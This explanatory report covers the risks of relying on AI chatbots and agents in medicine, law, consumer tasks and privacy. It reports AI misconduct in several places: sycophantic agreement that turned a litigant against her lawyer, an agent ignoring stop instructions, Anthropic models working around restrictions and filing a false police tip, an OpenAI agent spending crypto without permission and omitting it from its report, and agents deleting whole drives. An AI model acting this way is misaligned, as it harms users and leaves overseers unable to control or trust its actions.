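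In a trial in Kenya, giving clinicians help from a language model made no clear difference to how their patients fared. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, where some clinical officers, who provide much of the care there, had the model's help and others didn't. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the help and 2.0% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers found no sign that the AI had harmed anyone. People with no clinic nearby have more to gain from a model than these patients did, because their alternative is worse, but they also have more to lose, because no professional is there to catch its errors.

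## What happens when people rely on a chatbot in a legal dispute?

Legal mistakes are easier to study than medical ones, because judges sometimes write down what went wrong.

### How an invented case reaches a judge

Lawyers in the United States and many other countries support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A citation gives the parties' names, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court and the year. A language model learns this format easily, but there is no pattern to which decisions exist, so a chatbot can write a correctly formatted citation to a made-up decision.

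*Mata v. Avianca* was the first case of this kind to become widely known. A passenger sued an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would help his case. It supplied several that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court. His lawyers cited these decisions in a brief, and the airline's lawyers replied that they couldn't find them.

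Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to file copies of the decisions, and they filed text that ChatGPT had written. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it had answered yes. In June 2023, Castel sanctioned two lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Hicks (2026) quotes this line in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A search in any legal database would have shown that the cases were fake before the lawyers filed the brief. Even after the airline objected, they could have withdrawn it and apologised.

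Castel attached the *Varghese* text to his ruling with a "do not cite" watermark. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, imported the whole text anyway, with links to other invented cases. Within days, both replaced the text with an image.

### Invented, misquoted and misdescribed cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these incidents. Besides nonexistent cases, it records false quotations, misdescribed cases and citations of overturned decisions. These errors take very different amounts of skill to catch.

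| Error | What someone finds on checking | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Nothing at that citation, or an unrelated case | Looking up the citation |
| False quotation | A real decision without the quoted words | Searching the text of the decision |
| Misdescribed case | A real decision that doesn't support the argument | Reading and understanding the decision |
| Overturned case | A real decision that is no longer good law | Tracing what later courts did with it |

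A lawyer can correct one kind of error in an AI-revised brief and leave another in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer responsible for it admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version had no quotation marks around the false passages, but it described the cases just as inaccurately.

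### Counting the cases

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side isn't normally enough, although he includes a few decisions that discuss unconfirmed AI use. He leaves out fake citations with no apparent connection to AI.

By the end of December 2025, he had found about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026, the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

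Even this total misses many incidents, because somebody has to notice the error, the court has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision. If a party quietly withdraws an invented case, for example, it may never reach the database. Coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. A separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

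The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes this mainly to better models and tools, but some of the fall may come from delays in finding decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database had about 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, Charlotin found more than 200 older cases after the year ended, and he will probably find more from recent quarters.

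In a much larger study, Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025 and detected no spike in invalid citations after chatbots arrived. About 6% of citations were defective in every year they studied. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reproduces their summary.

The study shows that invented cases were not common enough to stand out, but there could still be thousands of them. Suppose the average filing cites 20 cases, and one filing in a hundred contains two invented ones. The share of defective citations would rise only from 6% to 6.1%, which would be very hard to detect among ordinary human errors. Human errors are also often less serious than invented cases. Someone who gets a page number wrong has usually still named a real case, which the reader can find. Sobel and colleagues similarly point out that technically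 imperfect citations often work in practice.

Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. That seems right for the court system as a whole, given how many documents people file, but a single case can still make someone lose a claim.

### Who files them

UNC Law Library reported in June 2026 that about 60% of the American cases in the database involve self-represented litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer, and about 40% involve lawyers. By comparison, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that self-represented litigants appear in only about a sixth of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The comparison is rough because about a third of the American decisions in the database come from state courts, where more people represent themselves.

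In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and identified 129 law firms and government offices behind the filings. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%.

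Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would make up much of the list even if their lawyers were no more careless than others. A large firm may also have junior staff who catch an invented case before anyone files it. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and too little support, which long predate chatbots and make an unreliable shortcut more tempting. Still, ignorance doesn't easily explain why five of the lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days.

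Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, but it is the best-known chatbot, so this is weak evidence that it makes more errors than its competitors.

### What happens to people without a lawyer

Courts' first response is usually mild. An older copy of Charlotin's database lists 30 decisions about self-represented people from 14 to 26 January 2026. Fourteen ended with just a warning, and seven had no penalty listed. In the other nine, courts imposed measures such as striking out arguments, ordering a litigant to amend a document or, in one case, requiring paper copies of every source cited. Only two litigants had to pay anything. One was fined $500, and the other had to contribute to the opponent's costs.

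One of the seven without a penalty was Ralph Massetti, who had cited cases that the court couldn't find. The defendants asked for sanctions, but the court recommended against imposing any because Massetti had no lawyer, had tried to correct the errors and had dropped the case. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeals court could find almost none of the decisions cited in a supplemental brief, but it still considered the merits of the appeal and warned about AI tools.

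*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that by March 2026, American courts had fined at least 24 self-represented people in cases involving AI, more than half of them since December. The largest award was against a man who claimed the rights to website names such as "a.com". He had to pay more than $66,000 of the other side's legal fees after repeatedly citing fake cases, even after apologising for earlier ones. In *Peters v. Banner Health*, one of the January decisions, the recommended outcome was dismissal "with prejudice", which would bar the litigant from bringing the claim again.

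Charlotin told Strom that hallucinations are often only one factor in a sanction, and that many of the people fined had also abused the courts in other ways. Someone who makes an honest mistake and admits it quickly will probably get a warning. But they may still lose the argument that the invented case was supposed to support, and lists of penalties don't include that loss.

### A settled claim and a second opinion from ChatGPT

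Relying on a chatbot in a legal dispute often causes bigger problems than invented citations. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI over a dispute that a former claimant, Graciela Dela Torre, had tried to reopen with ChatGPT's help. The account below comes from the insurer's complaint, which gives one side's allegations but also quotes the court that rejected her attempt.

Dela Torre had received disability payments for problems with her hands and elbows. Nippon stopped the payments in 2021, she sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all further claims about the policy, and the court dismissed the case permanently.

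A year later, she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and omissions. He disagreed and reminded her that she had signed away any further claims. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The motion argued, among other things, that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

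On 13 February 2025, the court refused to reopen Dela Torre's lawsuit. It held that the settlement was valid and wrote that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She had already started a new lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. By the time Nippon filed its complaint, she had filed 44 motions and similar documents in the new case, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without formal proof. Nippon says ChatGPT helped draft them all.

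One of those requests cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 decision about arbitration. Nippon's lawyers looked up the volume and page and found two unrelated cases, one about unpaid overtime and one about a missed promotion. When someone asked ChatGPT whether it knew *Carr v. Gateway*, it answered yes and gave the same volume, page and year. As in *Mata*, asking the chatbot to confirm its own citation did not reveal the error.

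But a genuine citation would not have saved the first lawsuit, which failed because Dela Torre had settled it. If the complaint is accurate, the expensive error came much earlier, when ChatGPT agreed with a frustrated Dela Torre that her lawyer was manipulating her. She had used it to check his advice, which was correct, and its answer turned her against him.

Steven Hinkley, a judge on the Alberta Court of Justice, says in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) that it has become harder to persuade people without lawyers to give up bad arguments. He suspects that chatbots are telling them the arguments are sound. This is one judge's impression, but it fits the evidence on sycophancy.

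Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* reports OpenAI's position that Dela Torre "was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool" and that her arguments were her own actions. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026).

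### Why specialist legal tools err too

Legal research companies sell AI tools that search a database of real decisions for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This should prevent most invented cases. The answer can still be wrong, because the search can return a decision on a different point of law, or one that a higher court has since overturned, and the model can misread the passages.

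Magesh and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. These rates show that searching real decisions did not solve the problem, but the companies have since updated their tools, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a lawyer would encounter an error today.

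More recent evidence is indirect. In Pfefferkorn's sample, Westlaw's AI tools appeared in six of the 34 cases that named a tool, and Lexis's in three. Calculating error rates from these counts would require knowing how many lawyers used each product and got a correct answer. The fall in new cases in Charlotin's database may reflect better tools, as he believes. It could also happen if tools stopped inventing cases and started misdescribing real ones, because opponents and judges would have a harder time spotting those errors.

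### What courts require

Some courts have responded with rules about checking citations and AI output. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A May 2025 standing order from a federal court in southern Texas warns both lawyers and self-represented litigants not to use AI without checking its output. Judges also impose such duties on individuals. In *Parker v. Labat*, a federal court in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach to every document he files there a sworn statement that he has personally checked every citation and quotation.

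Other courts, including several in Canada, ask people to disclose that they used AI. But Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Superior Court of Quebec, told Mach that many litigants ignore the requirement or don't realise that the tool they used was AI. A checking rule like Florida's avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the person used AI. It also fits Sobel and colleagues' argument that courts should not treat a bad citation differently because a machine produced it.

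A signature doesn't guarantee that the cases are real, though. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risks and then cite an invented case anyway. A self-represented person might sign in good faith after asking the chatbot whether its cases are real.

The work of checking often falls on the court. Hinkley says that when he reads submissions, he now also has to check whether the cited decisions exist and mean what the litigant thinks. Paquette adds that the documents have become longer and look more convincing, which makes them harder to sort quickly.

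### Does AI help people who can't afford a lawyer?

Many people who use a chatbot in court can't afford a lawyer. By June 2026, 51.4% of people who filled in an intake survey for Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project had reported using AI for their case, and Mach notes that the true share may be higher. Both Canadian judges said that these litigants' documents have become clearer and better organised. "The format gap has closed," Hinkley said, but he has seen no improvement in the arguments.

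More Americans are also going to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that self-represented people accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases from 2005 to 2022 and 16.8% in 2025, excluding prisoners and mass litigation. The number of their cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in simpler cases such as civil rights and consumer credit. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

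Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that this study relies on software to detect AI-written text, neglects other causes such as the economy, and blames people for using the only help they can afford. The objection about causes is fair, and Shah and Levy acknowledge that they can't prove AI caused the rise. But the share barely changed during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, so a weak economy alone is an unlikely explanation. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms are probably rare. It flagged 18% of complaints from early 2026, but that sample included lawyers' complaints, so the figure doesn't show how many self-represented people use AI.

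More people in court does not mean more people winning. Self-represented plaintiffs had poor prospects long before chatbots. They lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to research cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy looked at cases with a self-represented party that ended within 180 days, before and after the arrival of capable chatbots:

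| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The percentages are stable, but the number of cases has grown so much that every row includes more people. Settlements rose from roughly 390 per quarter to more than 900. If most of those people received money or another concession, they benefited in a way that counting only court victories would miss. But some defendants may settle weak claims because fighting them costs too much. A lawyer who defends employers told Strom that suits from people without lawyers can cost 10% to 15% more to defend than typical suits, partly because these plaintiffs file so many motions.

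These totals also mix people who used AI with people who didn't. AI could have helped some litigants while drawing in others with weaker claims, and the two effects would partly cancel out. *The New Pro Se* (2026) tries to separate AI users from non-users by looking for signs of AI in the complaints. After allowing for false alarms, it flagged about 14% of recent complaints that didn't use a standard form. It concludes that AI may help more people to enter court, but that access is uneven and doesn't necessarily lead to success. The growth also doesn't closely match the poorer groups usually discussed in debates about access to justice. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes the research as split between findings of little effect on outcomes and findings that judges dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often.

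None of this research covers people who never went to court, such as a tenant who used a chatbot to understand a letter from her landlord and then decided not to sue. Good legal advice often keeps people out of court, so studies of court records probably miss much of the benefit of chatbots. They also miss people who gave up a good claim because a chatbot wrongly told them it was hopeless.

### Do lawyers and laypeople belong in one category?

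A lawyer who cites an invented case has legal training, a professional duty to check and usually access to a research database. A tenant fighting an eviction may have none of these. Using the same term for both seems harsh, and courts already treat them differently. In January 2026, most of the self-represented people in Charlotin's list received a warning or less. That same month, a federal court in Florida ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs over two fabricated cases and to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience.

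But unsafe use depends on whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, and even the tenant can check whether a case exists. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes and no legal knowledge, and the Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offers free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. Filing an invented case is therefore unsafe use by either the tenant or the lawyer, although the lawyer deserves much more of the blame. The tenant may not know that she needs to check, which is a good reason for courts to tell her in plain language, as Paquette recommends.

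Laypeople have more trouble catching the error when a chatbot misdescribes a real case than when it invents one. A lawyer can read the decision and see that it doesn't help. A tenant can read it too, but she lacks the skill to work out what it means for her own dispute, and a lawyer's opinion may cost more than she can pay. If she had no reasonable way to discover the error, the harm comes only from a fault in the model. So if better tools replace invented cases with misdescribed ones, laypeople will make fewer avoidable mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones they had no fair chance of noticing.

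## What goes wrong when users hand over tasks and private information?

In the medical and legal cases, a person still had to act on the AI's output by eating the bromide or filing the brief. An agent acts for the user, so the user may learn of a mistake only after it has taken effect.

Consumer AI agents spread quickly in the autumn of 2026, when Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, explains that these agents use the same kind of model as a chatbot but run it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or sending a message. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next one, and this can continue while the user is asleep.

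An agent that takes many actions has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it takes 50 actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right. The chance of at least one wrong action is about 5% on a given day and about 78% over a month. Most of these errors would be trivial, like putting an email in the wrong folder. Irreversible errors matter more, such as sending a message or permanently deleting a file by mistake.

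### Which accounts, and which permissions

Users first decide what to connect to an agent. According to Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026), getting the full benefit of Muse, Meta's agent, means handing over an inbox, a calendar, a payment card and smart home accounts. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) emphasises that each person decides how much access to give. Users do have that choice, but an agent can't do much without access, so anyone who wants the product to work has a strong reason to grant it.

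Connecting an account usually gives an agent more information than the task needs. An agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history within seconds, a Toronto professor told Grantham-Philips, and disconnecting it later doesn't erase what it has already seen. Users can stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent received earlier. By default, Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*.

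Users and companies also disagree about what users have connected. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read notifications from his Messages app without his permission. Meta replied that this requires users to switch on two separate settings, and Aten said he had switched on neither. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) describes internal posts in which some of Meta's own staff made similar complaints, reporting that Muse had read Signal chats and posted bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. If Aten is right, the product was at fault and he did nothing unsafe, whereas Meta's account implies that he switched on both settings without understanding what they did together.

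The second decision is what the agent may do without asking. PPC Land reports that Muse asks before it sends an email or spends money. But according to SiliconANGLE, the software first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action, and asks the user only if it finds none. Once users grant a standing permission, they are therefore no longer asked about the actions it covers. People tend to grant such permissions during setup, when they know least about what the agent will do with them.

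### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in September 2026. Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. Robb wasn't home and didn't know anyone was coming.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reconstructs the evening from a message Muse later sent to Robb, the user. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer, also from Robb's account. Robb learned of this late that night.

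David Singleton, of the Muse team, said that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse was following instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer turned up. He later learned that he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to Marketplace, where his profile already contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. Both accounts could well be true, because Muse may have asked once, at setup, in words that Robb took to permit less than the software went on to do.

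In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, Arntz (2026) describes the general risk that an agent will treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit someone to a meeting. A human assistant told to "answer the messages" would probably know the difference, but software that only looks for a matching policy can't distinguish these permissions unless its designers made them separate.

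Some of what Muse did was wrong under any reading of the permission. Robb had never allowed it to claim that he was at home. For another item, Muse suggested that he would accept $100 less than his minimum, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him first. An instruction in a chat is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it is only more text for the model to process, while separate software enforces a permission setting. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such an instruction failing in a post on X in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and by her account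 her instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting emails, kept going despite the messages she sent from her phone, and stopped only when she ran to the computer. Her expertise did not prevent this, so Robb has little reason to rely on his own instruction. He has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

### The wiped drive

Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, wanted a small program to sort his pictures by rating. He asked Antigravity, a Google tool that writes and runs code from plain-language requests, to build it. On 27 November 2025, while clearing the project's temporary files, the tool ran a command that deleted his entire D drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, attempts to recover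 the files largely failed, and Google said it was investigating.

TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* adds that he had been using "Turbo mode", which Notebookcheck explains lets the tool carry out tasks fully autonomously. TechRadar calls him a developer, but OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) says he wasn't one. This matters because a programmer might have recognised the command as dangerous if the tool had shown it first, but a photographer probably wouldn't have. Turning off Turbo mode might only have given him a prompt he couldn't understand.

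Each incident needed several things to go wrong:

| | Robb's keyboard | Tassos M's drive |
|---|---|---|
| User's choices | Chose "always allow"; listed his home as the pickup point; left the agent alone for the day | Used Turbo mode on a computer that held his own files |
| Product's design | One permission apparently covered replying, agreeing a sale and giving out an address | One mode let the tool delete anything on the drive, with no way back through the Recycle Bin |
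| Model's fault | Claimed that he was at home; undercut his minimum price on another item | Deleted the whole drive instead of one folder |

The model was more at fault in the second case. Tassos M had asked for something harmless and got something entirely different, whereas Robb got roughly what he had authorised, carried out with poor judgement. But in both cases the designers could have prevented the worst of the damage without improving the model, by requiring the user's approval before an address left the account or by sending deleted files to the bin.

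A backup is the one precaution that works even when the user can't understand what the agent is doing. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and approved the deletion of temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. According to its explanation, quoted by Futurism, its script had treated the folder as a separate, empty one.

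The photographs also disappeared from Davidov's cloud storage, which many people would think of as a backup. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* reports that iCloud had already synced the new structure and that he had no separate Time Machine backup. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photographs at more than 15,000. Apple's support staff pointed him to a feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. If the couple had noticed the loss after five weeks instead of straight away, they would probably have lost the photographs for good.

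Even a real backup offers no protection if the agent can delete it. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, deleted an experienced developer's website data and its backups during a move between servers. The agent could not have deleted a copy on an unplugged external drive.

### When the model goes beyond what anyone asked

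In October 2026 Anthropic described a different problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

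No ordinary user was involved, so this wasn't unsafe use, and the main fault lay in the models' behaviour. But Anthropic did connect the models to the live internet, as a user might. The police also complained that the company took two months to detect and report the false tip. If a developer with logs and specialists can miss such an action for weeks, someone at home can hardly be expected to catch it.

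Users often learn what an agent did mainly from its own report, which may be incomplete. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. Muse, by contrast, gave Robb a fairly full account of the failed pickup, but too late to help.

### How often do people refuse?

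Most agents rely on approval prompts to catch bad actions. Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures reported by Techlicious. Anthropic says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate doesn't show that people approve carelessly, because a perfectly attentive user would also have approved 93% of the requests if that many were sensible. To measure carelessness, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests people approved.

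Another Anthropic analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. This is a reasonable strategy for programmers, who can see when the code is going wrong. It would have done little to help Tassos M, and it couldn't have helped Robb because he wasn't watching.

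Older research on phones suggests that most people don't read permission requests. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In a related online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Phones have changed a lot since then, but an agent's permissions are broader and harder to picture than an app's.

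People do heed some warnings, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of millions of browser warnings, found that people clicked through fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. One likely reason is that certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so people learned to dismiss them. An agent's prompts resemble certificate warnings because nearly all the actions it asks about are fine.

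The rule for when a check is worth making applies here too. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause $500 of damage, and careful reading catches half of these. Reading then saves an average of 25 cents per request, which is the value of about 45 seconds of your time at $20 an hour. If by the fortieth request of the day you only glance at the screen, and a glance catches one bad request in 50, it saves one cent. That is the value of less than two seconds, and the prompt now does little except record that you agreed.

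### Software written for people who can't read it

A person who can't program can now describe an app in ordinary words and have an AI system build it, a practice known as "vibe coding". They can test whether the app works by using it, but it is much harder for them to tell whether strangers can get at the data, because an insecure app looks and behaves the same as a secure one in normal use.

The security firm Veracode tested more than 100 language models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, using 80 programming tasks that could be completed either safely or unsafely. The models introduced a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked better but wasn't noticeably more secure. Veracode has a reason to publicise such flaws, because it sells tools for finding them.

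*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 200 requests for new features in real software projects. One of the best combinations of agent and model, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a working feature in 61% of cases, but one that was also secure in only 10.5%. Roughly five out of six working features were therefore insecure. The tasks were unusually prone to security mistakes, because the team had chosen ones where human programmers had also introduced vulnerabilities, and far stronger models have since replaced those tested. The gap between the two percentages is what matters most for lay users, because they can see whether a feature works but not whether it is secure.

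Real apps built by non-programmers seem to do better than the 10.5% figure would suggest, but still badly. In 2025 Matt Palmer, an employee of the coding company Replit, examined 1,645 apps made with Lovable, a competing product aimed at people without coding skills. He found that 170 of them let outsiders read information such as names, email addresses and financial details.

The best-known exposure came in early 2026 from Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written any of its code. Researchers at the security firm Wiz soon found that they could read its database, including private messages, about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents. The database lacked rules limiting what each visitor could read. Wiz told Schlicht, and the site fixed the problem within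 hours.

Schlicht is a technology entrepreneur, so he had better access to expert help than most people who build an app this way. The model wrote faulty code, and he launched the site without a review that would have found the problem. The people at risk had no part in writing the code or launching the site. It would be unfair to expect someone who can't read code to check it line by line. But they can ask a programmer to look at it before they collect other people's data, or they can build something that stores none, such as a meal planner for their own use, which can have security flaws without hurting anyone.

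### Chats that users thought were private

Users hand over access when they use an agent or an app. They also expose private information by typing it into a chatbot and then pressing the wrong button.

In July 2025 Fast Company reported that Google searches were turning up thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health, sex or family conflict. Users who created a link to share a chat could also tick a box to make the chat "discoverable", with a note in smaller type that it could then appear in web searches. People who ticked the box may have thought it let anyone with the link open the chat. OpenAI removed the option within days, and its security chief said it had created too many opportunities for accidental sharing.

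Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Pressing Grok's share button created a public web page that search engines could find, with no checkbox or warning. As with ChatGPT, users believed that a shared link reaches only the people who receive it. Careful reading could have prevented the mistake in ChatGPT, but Grok users could have avoided it only by never sharing anything, so the blame falls almost entirely on Grok's design.

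Meta's AI app launched in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover, and by June users were filling it with questions they were unlikely to ask in public. Silberling, in TechCrunch's *The Meta AI app is a privacy disaster* (2025), found a request for help with a character reference for an employee in legal trouble, which included the employee's full name. Meta pointed out that chats were private by default and that publishing one took more than one tap. Despite these safeguards, people kept publishing chats by accident, presumably because few of them expected an assistant to contain a social network. Some of the posts may have been jokes or deliberate, and the feed doesn't show how many people knew they were posting publicly, but the employee surely didn't choose to appear there.

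### Confidential material at work

Employees deliberately paste information into chatbots but don't think of this as disclosing it. In 2023, soon after Samsung's chip division allowed staff to use ChatGPT, Korean media reported three leaks in about three weeks. Two employees had pasted in source code to have it corrected or improved, and a third had used ChatGPT to turn a recorded meeting into minutes. Samsung later banned such tools on company devices.

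Senior people with security training do this too. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US agency that protects government networks, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents weren't classified but were marked for official use only. He had obtained special permission to use ChatGPT while it was blocked for most other staff in his department, and the uploads set off automatic security alerts. People can easily mistake permission to use a tool for permission to put anything into it, much as Robb's permission to answer messages turned out to include giving out his address.

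What an AI company may do with a conversation can depend on the type of account. OpenAI may train its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on those from business accounts. An employee logged in to the wrong account sees almost no difference on the screen. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, for example by uploading company information to public tools. That figure doesn't show how often anyone was harmed, since a pasted contract may sit unread on a server until the AI company deletes it.

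### Are conversations with an AI system legally privileged?

In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally keeps the other side in a case from obtaining confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice from a lawyer. The work-product doctrine separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit. People who describe their legal troubles to a chatbot may expect similar protection.

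Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing federal fraud charges, had used Claude to work out possible defences after learning he was under investigation. He later gave the resulting documents to his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 of them on devices it seized, and his lawyers argued that the prosecutors couldn't use them. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against him in *United States v. Heppner*.

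Rakoff reasoned that the conversations weren't between a client and an attorney, because Claude isn't a lawyer. He also found that they weren't confidential, because the privacy policy Heppner had accepted allowed Anthropic to collect what users type and disclose it to others, including government authorities. Giving the documents to Heppner's lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. The work-product doctrine didn't apply because his lawyers hadn't asked him to do the research. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if they had.

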